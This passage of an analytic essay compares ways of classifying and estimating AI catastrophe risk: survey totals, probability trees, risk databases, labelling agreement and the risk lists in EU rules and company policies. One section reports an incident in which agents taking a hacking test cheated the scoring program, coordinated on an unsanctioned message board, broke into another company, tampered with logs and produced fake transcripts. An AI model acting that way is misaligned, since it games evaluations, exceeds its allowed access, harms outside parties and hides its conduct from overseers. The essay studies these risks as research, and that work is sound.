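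One disaster could also make a second unlikely, if it led governments to restrict AI tightly. The catastrophes would then seldom happen in the same period, and the total probability would be closer to the sum of the separate probabilities. Some of the institute's forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe on that scale could happen.

The survey's experts also estimated a total directly, which provides a rough check on the 89% figure. They were asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and the median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and at most a 25% chance by 2031. The Delphi threshold is the same for money but far higher for deaths, so the Delphi total should be lower unless losses such as the collapse of democracy make up the difference. Treating the 24 Delphi risks as independent gives a total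 more than three times the survey's 2031 figure.

Heavy overlap between the 24 risks would explain much of this gap, but probably not all of it. Even the Delphi study's lower limit of 21.5% is close to the institute's figure for a disaster that could be far smaller. The Delphi experts may also have been more pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

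In the press release, Neil Thompson, one of the study's authors, calls it "incredibly worrisome" that experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe "across so many areas". His comparison with nuclear power and aviation, where people would treat a risk of that size as intolerable, is a stronger reason for concern than the number of areas, because it holds even for a single 10% risk. Seventeen more such estimates add to the concern, but nobody knows by how much. The number of areas also depends on how finely someone divides the subject, and people's estimates tend to shift with the number of categories they are offered (partition dependence).

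The argument from many routes is still useful for prevention, because closing one route leaves the others open. Anyone who claims that the total risk is small has to show that every route is improbable. Anyone who claims that it is large has to show that one route is likely on its own or that several are largely separate.

### Counting each case under one cause

The easiest remedy is a rule that assigns each catastrophe to one category, for example by its first or decisive cause. Saeri and colleagues could have told experts, in one extra sentence, to count any deliberate use of AI as a weapon only under "weapons and cyberattacks", so that the bioweapon was counted once.

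A rule like this fixes the total but makes the figure for each category depend on the rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that three kinds of catastrophe are possible and that at most one of them will happen:

| Catastrophe | Probability | Category by first cause | Category by decisive cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody uses an obedient AI system to attack a country | 4% | Misuse | Misuse |
| A misaligned system causes a disaster, without any race between developers | 3% | Misalignment | Misalignment |
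| A race leads a company to release a misaligned system, which causes a disaster | 5% | Structural risk | Misalignment |

The total is 12% under both rules, but misalignment accounts for 3% under the first and 8% under the second. A funder who saw only the lower figure could badly underestimate the value of alignment research, which might prevent both kinds of disaster involving a misaligned system.

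The rules are also hard to apply. It is unclear which cause counts as the first, since the race between companies has causes of its own, such as distrust between governments. It is just as unclear which cause was decisive if the disaster needed both the race and the misaligned system. Forecasters would have to answer these questions about events that have not happened, and two who disagreed would be estimating different things under the same heading.

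Even a perfect rule doesn't deal with two separate catastrophes in the same period. If society can recover from the losses, the forecaster also has to count only the first catastrophe in the period, or the sum will still be too high.

### A tree of exclusive branches

A probability tree avoids double-counting by asking questions in order, with each answer leading to a different branch. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses a popular nickname for the chance that AI ends in disaster, defines doom as human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The tree begins with the chance that transformative AI arrives (*p*<sub>1</sub>) and the chance that it then takes over (*p*<sub>2</sub>). A takeover ends well only if the AI is both well aligned and corrigible, meaning that people can still correct it. The chances of failure at these two last steps are *p*<sub>3</sub> and *p*<sub>4</sub>,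 and two branches lead to doom:

*p*(doom) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>3</sub>)*p*<sub>4</sub>

The factor (1 − *p*<sub>3</sub>) prevents double-counting by limiting the second branch to futures without the first failure. With invented values of 80%, 50%, 20% and 10%, the branches come to 8% and 3.2%, for a total of 11.2%. Without the factor, the total would be 12%, because futures with both failures would be counted twice.

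Mutually exclusive branches can still leave out a danger. In this tree, extinction occurs only in futures with an AI takeover, so there is no branch for someone using an obedient AI system to design a virus that kills everyone. Adding that branch means adding a question at the right point, and each added question needs a probability that depends on all the earlier answers.

A tree can give mixed cases their own branch. Misuse and misalignment would need four branches: both, only misuse, only misalignment, and neither. With 24 categories, the tree would need almost 16.8 million branches, so a forecaster has to merge most categories before building it.

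The branches also have to actually be mutually exclusive. Sienicki and Sienicki's division of existential outcomes into those with and without a civilisation-scale catastrophe meets this condition, but they warn that their three end states (extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment) may overlap. For example, survivors of a collapse could also have lost all influence over their future, so adding the probabilities of the end states would count that outcome twice.

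Other models allow for the overlap and are used to measure it. A fault tree joins failures with "and" and "or" gates, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that it can identify the critical combinations of failures and estimate their probability. A Bayesian network links events such as "AI is misaligned" and "safeguards fail", and records how the chance of one changes if another happens. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian networks partly because they allow a model's assumptions to be inspected. If the modeller doesn't know which event causes which, a mathematical tool called a copula can describe how strongly the events tend to occur together.

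These models would suit the Delphi categories better than simple addition, but they need numbers the survey did not collect. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that few methods exist for assigning probabilities to catastrophe scenarios, and that people dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists dependence between pathways as an unsolved problem. A detailed network built on guesses could produce a precise total that deserves little more trust than a rough one.

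### One total, divided afterwards

A forecaster can also estimate the total probability of catastrophe first and then divide it among the causes. The total can't exceed 100%, however many causes there are, and splitting a category in two only divides its share.

The Forecasting Research Institute similarly separated AI from other dangers by asking for the chance of a catastrophe from any cause that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and for the chance of one related to AI. The median expert put these at 15% and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The institute then calculated AI's share of the risk for each respondent. The median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

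The drawback is that disagreement moves from the total to the shares. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others considered the main non-AI dangers substantial risks in their own right. Two people could therefore expect the same pandemic, made slightly more likely by AI, and disagree about whether to count it in AI's share.

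Shares that add up to 100% also hide joint causes. As with the avalanche in Clarke and Whittlestone's argument, a race and a misaligned system may each be necessary for the same deaths. Giving each half of the probability would suggest that removing the race prevents only half of those catastrophes, when it would prevent them all. A forecaster can avoid this by letting the shares overlap and reporting how much of the total probability would disappear without each cause. Those figures are more useful for prevention, but they shouldn't be summed because they can add up to more than 100%.

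A single total is also harder to check. The Delphi experts could draw on their knowledge of a particular field, such as cybercrime, whereas nobody specializes in every route. A forecaster who starts from the total and then divides it among the routes may forget one, and the division won't reveal the omission because the remaining shares will still add up to 100%.

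## Labelling on several axes and testing agreement

Someone classifying AI risks can use several axes at once, giving each risk one label for who caused it, another for whether anyone meant it and another for what it damaged. Readers can then search by whichever label they need. But the person labelling has to make several judgments about every case, and each of them can be wrong.

### The AI Risk Repository

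Slattery and colleagues built their database this way. They searched academic databases and preprint servers in April 2024, asked experts what they had missed, and have added documents since. The version that appeared in the journal *Patterns* in 2026 contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Each risk has three causal labels:

- *Entity*: whether a decision or action by humans or by an AI system causes the risk.
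- *Intent*: whether the risk is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- *Timing*: whether the risk arises before or after deployment, which here means use by the public and not only by developers.

Each label also has an "other" option for cases that are unclear or fit both values. A separate domain label places a risk in one of seven domains and one of 24 subdomains, such as unfair discrimination or cyberattacks. Slattery and colleagues could assign a domain to 1,506 of the risks, or 87%.

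The researchers started both schemes from existing lists, tried them on samples of risks and revised them until the categories stopped changing. The causal scheme grew out of a 2016 list by Roman Yampolskiy, which combined timing with causes such as "on purpose", "by mistake" and "independently". Its causes mixed two axes, since "independently" refers to the AI system and the other two refer to intent. Separating entity from intent gives the scheme categories for harm that people cause unintentionally and harm that AI systems cause deliberately.

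"Intentional" has a wide meaning in this scheme. It covers any outcome that somebody expected, which includes what lawyers call oblique intent.

The first version, from 2024, was less than half the size, and its proportions were different:

| Label | 2024: 777 risks from 43 documents | 2026: 1,725 risks from 74 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: AI | 51% | 42% |
| Entity: human | 34% | 38% |
| Entity: other | 15% | 20% or 21% (the paper gives both) |
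| Intentional | 35% | 35% |
| Unintentional | 37% | 35% |
| Intent: other | 27% | 30% |
| Before deployment | 10% | 13% |
| After deployment | 65% | 62% |
| Timing: other | 24% | 25% |

The share of risks with AI as the cause fell by nine percentage points when the set of documents changed, so the drop doesn't mean that AI systems became less dangerous. Slattery and colleagues counted each description of a risk without recording how likely or severe the risk is. A danger that ten authors describe therefore counts ten times, and a minor nuisance counts as much as human extinction.

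The labels are more informative in combination. The most common combination is harm that people cause intentionally after deployment (18% of all risks), followed by harm that AI systems cause unintentionally after deployment (14%). These roughly match the old categories of misuse and accident. Adding up the published figures across all timings shows what that pair leaves out:

| | Intentional | Unintentional |
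|---|---|---|
| Humans | About 23% | About 9% |
| AI systems | About 8% | About 20% |

About a sixth of the risks involve either people who do harm unintentionally or AI systems that do it intentionally. Someone who could choose only "misuse" or "accident" would have to put these risks in a category that fits them badly. The figure for intentional harm by AI systems may be slightly too low, because the paper omits its pre-deployment share, which is below 2%.

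The main weakness of the causal labels is that they depend on how an author describes the event. Slattery and colleagues labelled each risk as its source presented it, without inferring anything further. If an author described the invented blackout as sabotage by a manager, the label would be "human, intentional". If the author instead described an agent that exceeded its orders, it would probably be "AI, unintentional". A full account of both would fall under "other", together with risks whose cause is unclear. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks emerge from interactions between people and AI, which labelling the cause as one or the other simplifies.

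They also have no figure for how consistently people apply the labels. One reviewer labelled each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would agree. The paper reports 91% agreement between two people, but only on the separate task of deciding which of 23 documents were relevant to the review.

### Chin's seven dimensions

Chin uses more axes on fewer cases. Each dimension comes with suggested safeguards, so that someone who has labelled a risk can look up what to do about it:

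| Dimension | Possible values | One suggested safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional; unintentional | Customer checks, for intentional harm |
| Competency | The AI succeeds at something harmful; it fails at something useful | Tests of dangerous capabilities, for harmful success |
| Entity | Humans; AI; a combination | Better visibility into what agents do, for AI |
| Polarity | One agent; several | Maps of how the agents interact, for several |
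| Linearity | A direct chain of events; feedback loops and cascades | Safety analysis of the whole system, for loops and cascades |
| Reach | Internalized; externalized | Impact assessments, for harm to third parties |
| Order | A first effect; a consequence of an earlier effect | Evaluation in real-world use, for later consequences |

These values allow 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 192 combinations. Chin applies the dimensions to six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Chin enters "variable" where a dimension isn't central to a risk. If that means any value is possible, the six risks in Chin's summary table cover 31 of the 192 combinations. Some of the other 161 may be impossible, and others may be risks that nobody has examined. Chin does not present the six as a complete list.

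Entity is "variable" for four of the six: cyber offence, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. For cyber offence, Chin says that AI systems could in theory carry out an attack without any human involvement. That is a good reason not to choose one value, but a single row then covers both a criminal with a capable tool and an AI system acting alone, which the entity label was supposed to separate. A sorter could solve this by giving each version its own row.

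Very different risks can have the same labels on all seven dimensions. A biological attack and a cyberattack by humans do, for example. A cyberattack by one AI system and a sudden AI takeover also share all seven values with each other, if the takeover is intentional. None of the dimensions covers what people lose, so a pandemic and a wrecked power grid can get the same labels.

A different problem with the "reach" label is that Chin does not always apply it as defined. Chin calls a risk internalized if the harm falls mostly on those "directly involved in the chain of activity", and externalized if it extends beyond them. Chin labels a biological attack internalized, but by this definition it should be externalized, because people who catch a released disease had no part in making or releasing it. The paper's own historical example is the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed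 five people and infected 17 others. The table also lists sudden loss of control as internalized, although Chin gives human extinction as its consequence.

Chin may regard the targets of an attack as involved in it, unlike people harmed by a power station's emissions. That distinction could work for a letter addressed to a senator, but an epidemic spreads far beyond the chosen targets. A policymaker who trusted the label would also skip the safeguards for harm to third parties.

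Chin adds a pathway to each risk, which gives some of the detail missing from the labels. In the biological example, a company develops and releases an AI tool for designing biological molecules, and a malicious person uses it to design, produce and release a disease. The developer can limit the tool's capabilities at the start of the pathway, and health authorities can prepare for a pandemic at the end. The format of hazard, event and consequence suits this case, but it suits environmental damage and war less well, because emissions build up without any single event and, Chin writes, almost anything could trigger a war in an already unstable world. Each pathway is one example scenario, without probabilities.

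Chin also labels gradual loss of control in two different ways. The section on that risk marks competency and order as "variable", while the summary table marks them as "competent" and "first-order". If two of seven labels can differ within one paper, two people labelling independently could easily disagree on more.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest test is to give two people the same cases and calculate the percentage they label the same way. This figure can be misleading because people also agree by chance. If nearly all the cases are misuse, two people who write "misuse" most of the time without reading carefully will often agree.

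Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of matching labels, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected if each sorter assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

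Suppose that two people sort two sets of 100 cases into misuse and misalignment, and that their disagreements are evenly split in both directions:

| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose misuse | 40 | 75 |
| Both choose misalignment | 40 | 5 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

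In the lopsided set, each sorter chooses misuse 85 times out of 100, so chance alone would give 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5% agreement. The sorters agree equally often in both sets, but in the lopsided set they show little ability to pick out the same cases of misalignment.

High agreement shows that people can apply a rule consistently, not that the rule is useful. Critch and Russell's prime-number scheme, for example, would give a kappa close to 1.

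### Agreement on incidents in the news

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) collected news reports of AI incidents and labelled them with a version of Slattery and colleagues' scheme, plus a risk level from the EU's AI Act. For a benchmark of 2,285 incidents, a language model suggested labels, two experts reviewed each incident independently, and a third settled disagreements. The experts' kappa was 0.74, which Zhang and colleagues call "substantial" agreement.

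This is encouraging but hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues give a single kappa for the whole scheme, which doesn't show whether the experts agreed on intent as much as they did on timing. The experts also started from the same suggested labels. If both accepted a doubtful label because the model had proposed it, they would agree without having judged it independently, and kappa would not correct for that.

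A language model then labelled the full collection of 54,386 incidents. On the benchmark, it matched the experts' final labels for entity in 80% of cases, for intent in 78%, for timing in 94% and for risk level in only 54%. It probably matched so often on timing mainly because most incidents in the news happen after deployment, as in the lopsided example. Its F1 score for timing, which drops when a model handles rare labels badly, was only 0.34 out of 1.

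Errors also accumulate across axes. If the model's mistakes on entity, intent and timing were independent, it would get all three right in about 59% of cases (0.80 × 0.78 × 0.94). Zhang and colleagues recommend using the labels to study large numbers of incidents, not to judge individual ones.

Sorters also have to agree on what counts as one case. Zhang and colleagues first treated reports A, B and C as the same incident if A matched B and B matched C. This grouped more than 260,000 reports into one "incident". They then switched to a stricter rule, which requires a new report to match every report already in the group. In a test, the stricter rule produced 476 incidents, compared with 351 in the reference list. Splitting incidents this way can change the share of incidents attributed to each cause even if every label is correct.

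### Separating source, failure and harm

Researchers who study AI agents have developed a scheme that labels where a risk comes from, how the agent fails, and what harm results. These labels correspond roughly to actor, mechanism and outcome. Intent has no label of its own and appears only within some of the risk sources, such as "malicious user instruction".

*AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, explains the separation. Existing lists put "prompt injection" beside "unauthorized access", although the first is a source of risk and the second is a consequence, and one case can involve both. The paper's introduction calls unauthorized access a harmful consequence, but a later section calls it a way the agent behaves. Breaking into an account is both an action by the agent and a harm to the account's owner, so even a scheme designed to separate mechanism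 from outcome needs a rule for such cases.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, provide one. Their collection contains 1,000 simulated agent runs, about half of them unsafe. For each unsafe run, sorters choose the earliest factor that made it unsafe as the source, the dominant unsafe behaviour as the failure mode, and the main consequence as the harm. Three graduate students then labelled 50 unsafe runs independently, and Li and colleagues compared their choices with the final labels:

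| Label | Number of categories | Average match | Approximate match after correcting for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | 8 | 84.7% | 0.83 |
| Failure mode | 14 | 67.3% | 0.65 |
| Real-world harm | 10 | 84.7% | 0.83 |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes labels are spread evenly across the categories. With so many categories, chance explains little of the agreement. People found the failure mode hardest to identify, partly because it has the most categories, some of which, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, are close in meaning. If the students' errors on the three labels were independent, a student would match all three in about 48% of runs.

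Real incidents would probably produce less agreement. Li and colleagues first chose labels for the source, failure and harm, then had AI models write runs to fit them. Even so, reviewers who checked the whole collection before its release changed at least one of the three labels in 129 of the 497 unsafe runs.

Labellers can disagree even about whether there is a failure to classify. *AgentDoG* describes an earlier set of 500 runs that four AI models from different families labelled safe or unsafe. All four agreed on 273 runs, and human experts reviewed the other 227. Naming the type of failure was harder still for AI models. In Li and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March 2026, identified the right source in 33.6% of unsafe runs and the right failure mode in 13.5%. Automated labels of this kind would therefore need thorough human checks.

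Sorters trained on one scheme can agree perfectly among themselves and still give the opposite answer from sorters trained on another about who caused a harm. *ASTRA*, a risk framework for India (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), discusses a user who makes malicious deepfakes with an AI system. It places the root cause in the system's design, because the system lacked safeguards, and counts a risk as an AI safety risk if a new version of the AI could reduce it. Under Slattery and colleagues' scheme, sorters would label the same deepfakes "human, intentional" if the source described them as a user's work.

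### The Hugging Face break-in on all four axes

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a test of hacking skills. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

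noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to stay isolated used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds that the agents had found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats.

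In November, California sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Both accounts can be true, but they lead to different labels:

| Axis | Following METR's account of motive | Following California's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The agents meant to break in, as a way to beat the test | OpenAI did not want the attack but should have expected it |
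| Actor | The agents | OpenAI |
| Mechanism | Agents that wanted a high score cheated, worked together and went beyond the test | OpenAI's safeguards were too weak to contain agents with hacking skills |
| Outcome | A breach of another company's systems | The same breach, and danger to the public |

The label on the intent axis depends on whose intent the sorter records. The break-in was an expected result of what the agents were doing, so Slattery and colleagues' definition would make it intentional on the agents' part. It would be unintentional on OpenAI's part unless the lawsuit produces evidence that the company actually expected an attack. "Foreseeable" means only that OpenAI should have expected one, which is closer to negligence.

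METR's account of motive also affects whether the case is misalignment or a mistake in Google DeepMind's sense. If an agent sincerely believed during a hacking test that an outside system was a permitted target, that would point to a mistake. Attempts to trick the scoring program count against this reading, as does at least one agent's refusal to take part because it considered another agent's conduct malicious. But the evidence for motive comes largely from the agents' own records, which are not fully reliable. Greenblatt reports that agents tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake.

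An actor label is more useful when it allows joint causes. Chin's entity dimension has a value for a combination of humans and AI, so it would record both OpenAI and the agents. Slattery and colleagues' scheme would put a source that blamed both under "other". Neither label would show that hundreds of agents acted together, but Chin's polarity dimension would.

To label the mechanism, Li and colleagues look for the earliest factor that made the run unsafe. Their eight sources include malicious users, compromised tools and failures within the agent, but not a developer's weak containment. A sorter would therefore probably have to choose the agent's own failure, which would leave California's explanation out of the record. For an agent that joined in after reading the message board, a sorter might instead choose one of the sources that cover misleading information in the agent's surroundings.

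The earliest factor could also predate the test. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If they did here, the chain began with OpenAI's training choices. A sorter who saw only the period OpenAI chose could miss an earlier cause. Greenblatt writes that OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from July 7 to July 13, while Redwood Research's web version (2026) of the report covers events from June 26.

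Timing is also awkward to label. If OpenAI had not yet released the models, Slattery and colleagues' definition would place the attack before deployment, even though the attack had already reached another company.

The accounts differ least on outcome. In Li and colleagues' scheme, the breach would be "security and system integrity harm", whoever was responsible. The remaining question is whether to record only the damage done or also the danger the incident revealed. A database could have a separate column for each, so that readers could distinguish a near miss from both an ordinary security breach and a catastrophe.

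## How the choice of axis steers research and policy

A framework that has a heading for misuse but none for races between developers may lead its readers to neglect races. But its authors may have left races out because they had already decided to work on something else. Someone who says that categories steer research and policy could be making any of three claims:

- *Categories draw attention.* People give more thought and money to a danger that has its own heading. An experimenter can test this by giving similar groups different lists of the same dangers and comparing their answers.
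- *Categories set duties.* Once a law or a company policy adopts a list, people have to act on the dangers it names. The evidence would be a difference in how companies treat listed and unlisted risks, especially if it appeared only after the rule took effect.
- *Priorities come first.* An organisation decides what to work on and then fits categories to that decision. Dates and stated reasons are the best evidence here, for instance if the organisation was already doing the work before it published the list.

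A critic needs to know why the work is missing. Adding a heading could help if the organisation overlooked the work, but it would do little if the organisation never meant to do it.

### Experiments with different lists

The best experimental evidence about attention comes from outside AI. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people how often various problems would keep a car from starting. One group saw a list of six named causes plus "all other problems", and attributed 7.8% of failures on average to that last category. Another group saw the same list without the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had attributed 39% of failures to those three causes, so the second group should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

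Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that partition dependence arises because people start by giving every category an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, people's probabilities leaned towards an equal split across whatever categories the researchers offered. People who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, but even specialists in decision analysis showed some.

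A simple formula captures the idea. If a list has *n* categories and *w* is the weight a person gives to equal shares, then:

reported share = *w* × 1/*n* + (1 − *w*) × believed share

Suppose, with invented figures, that *w* is a quarter and a forecaster believes misalignment accounts for 30% of the risk and misuse for 70%. Given those two categories, the forecaster would assign 35% to misalignment. If the list instead split misalignment into three categories and left misuse whole, the forecaster would assign the three about 41% in total, even though their beliefs had not changed.

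*Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes the same tendency in people who divide money. *Corporate Capital Allocation* (Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo, 2011) found a similar tilt towards equal shares in how companies divide investment among their business units. This is the closest parallel to a foundation dividing a safety budget among headings. The foundation could check for the effect by having two groups of staff divide the same budget using different lists of headings.

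The effect applies less directly to expert panels. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated each of the 24 risks separately, so a longer list would not have shifted probability between risks. But for each risk they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, and equal shares would put 20% on "catastrophic". If *w* were a quarter, an expert who believed the chance of catastrophe was 2% would have reported 6.5%, and one who believed it was zero would have reported 5%.

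The survey did not measure *w*, but the experts' knowledge and their exchange of reasons between rounds should both have reduced it. A pull towards 20% couldn't have raised the two highest averages, which were above 20%. However, it could partly explain why the survey found at least a 5% chance of catastrophe for every risk. A future study could test this by giving half the panel a scale that splits the top level in two.

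The Delphi study also asked the experts which three of the 24 risks concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, while 22.1% chose "disinformation and influence" and 21.6% chose "loss of consensus reality". If the survey had combined the last two, between 22.1% and 43.7% of the experts would have chosen the combined risk, which might have put it first. Splitting a subject can therefore lower its rank in a vote, even though it tends to raise the subject's share of a budget.

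### Two of DeepMind's four areas

The research plan that Shah and colleagues wrote for Google DeepMind is a useful test because they give their reasons for each step:

1. They want technical measures against severe harm, so they sort by safeguard, which produces their four areas.
2. They leave mistakes out because they expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe harm of this kind.
3. They leave structural risks out because many of these need their own solutions, often new norms or institutions, which an AI developer would find hard to create.
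4. Misuse and misalignment remain, and receive the whole technical programme.

The two omissions have different justifications. Shah and colleagues consider severe harm from mistakes unlikely, but they don't say that about structural risks, which they call "a much bigger category". The plan is therefore closer to a division of labour than to a ranking of dangers, with a developer's engineers taking the problems they can work on and leaving the rest to governments and other institutions.

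This fits the claim that priorities come first. The plan's purpose was technical research, and a sorting rule based on safeguards favours dangers for which engineers have safeguards. The rule could still influence people afterwards, because a new researcher who learned the field from the plan would find detailed problems to solve under two headings and almost none under the others.

Shah and colleagues reply that much of their technical work will also help with structural risks. If developers could train a model towards any target, governments could regulate models with loosely worded rules. For example, a law might require all trading systems to avoid destabilising the market, and it wouldn't have to list every forbidden trade.

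This is a reasonable defence, but it depends on someone using the technique across an industry. By the paper's definition, better alignment of one system would not have prevented a structural harm. Regulators therefore still need the authority and the will to make good use of the tools that technical research provides.

### Gaps in the lists and in the research

Slattery and colleagues found that only 7% of the frameworks in their database (about five of 74 documents) cover multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact. Only 3% (about two) cover AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could themselves be harmed. They suggest that future classifications might need to cover more of these risks.

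A heading may cover few documents because its topic is neglected or because of when the documents were collected. More than half came from the original search in 2024, before companies used AI agents as widely as they do now.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found a similar gap in company research. They sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found few or no papers in several areas, including multi-agent safety. They did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to work on multi-agent safety. If incentives explain the gap, a new heading alone won't close it. Their count is more than two years old. It also sorts papers by research approach instead of by type of risk, so it doesn't measure how much work each category of catastrophe receives.

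The Delphi study shows that even giving a risk its own category may not be enough if the scale has no measure for the harm. Experts rated AI welfare, but none of the study's ten areas of harm included harm to AI systems, so Saeri and colleagues told them to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Many found this difficult, and the researchers left the results out of their main figures.

### The EU's four mandatory risks

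Duties are easier to trace than attention because the rules are public. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its experts assumed when drafting it that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the rules on systemic risk, according to the English text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

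Companies that sign the code must always assess the four risks it names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For each risk, a company must write scenarios, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable, and it must report its process to the EU's AI Office.

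A risk that isn't on the list goes through more steps. The company first draws up its own list of dangers to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include major accidents, environmental damage and the concentration of power. The company then considers whether each danger is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale. If it decides a danger is systemic, it must write scenarios, run tests and make estimates for that danger too.

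A company must assess all four listed risks, including cyber offence. It can drop an unlisted risk, such as concentration of power, if it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. The company must also define measurable levels of risk, based on what the model can do, for each listed risk. For other risks, it may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable.

Both steps disadvantage structural risks. The code covers risks "stemming from the model", and a race between five companies doesn't stem from any one of their models. The code does list interactions with other AI systems as a possible source of risk, so a diligent company could include some multi-agent dangers, but a less diligent one could probably justify leaving them out.

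### Capability thresholds in company policies

Companies had their own lists before the code existed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies. All twelve policies set capability thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. According to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), Anthropic calls them "capability thresholds", Google DeepMind "critical capability levels", and OpenAI "high" and "critical" capabilities.

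OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "high" if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon. It reaches "critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or, when connected to laboratory equipment, could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. For AI that improves AI, a model reaches "high" if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of "critical" is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months.

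In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The table compares both OpenAI documents with the 2025 policies of two competitors. Anthropic replaced its 2025 policy in February 2026.

| Capability | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Anthropic, version 2.2 |
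|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Thresholds | Tiers | Threshold | Thresholds |
| Cyberattacks | Thresholds | Tiers | Threshold | Under study |
| Speeding up AI research | Thresholds | Part of the loss-of-control tiers | Thresholds | Thresholds |
| Other loss of control | Under study | Provisional tiers | Exploratory approach | No separate threshold |
| Manipulation | Not tracked | Under study | Threshold | No threshold |

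None of these policies has a threshold for a commercial race or for people's gradual loss of influence. OpenAI's criteria help explain why. OpenAI tracks a capability only if tests can measure it, it could plausibly lead to severe harm, and existing tools could not already cause that harm. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. A company can test whether a model finds security flaws, but it has no comparable test for whether society is becoming too dependent on AI.

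Capability thresholds have an advantage over the intent axis because a company can test for a dangerous ability without predicting who will use it.

The category still affects which safeguards are required. At the "high" level, OpenAI requires protection against theft of the model in all three of its tracked areas. It also requires safeguards against misuse for weapons and cyberattacks, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) points out that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that was "high" only in improving AI would therefore need only protection against theft, though OpenAI's main worry about such models is that people could lose control of them. OpenAI partly covers this gap by suggesting a report on misalignment safeguards for models that can also carry out long plans without human direction.

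### Manipulation as a test case

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation helps separate the three claims, because the company has changed its list more than once. Its first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion. The April 2025 version dropped it, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the company in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* for downgrading and excluding key risks. Three months later, the EU published its code with harmful manipulation on the list, and the subject returned in OpenAI's 2026 document. A legal duty can explain this return more easily than the company's own priorities can, since OpenAI had recently removed the subject.

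But OpenAI provides little detail under the new heading on manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory", gives no tiers, and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is hard to reconcile with the code's requirement of measurable tiers for all four listed risks. However, the public document is only a summary, and the full version that OpenAI must give the AI Office may contain more.

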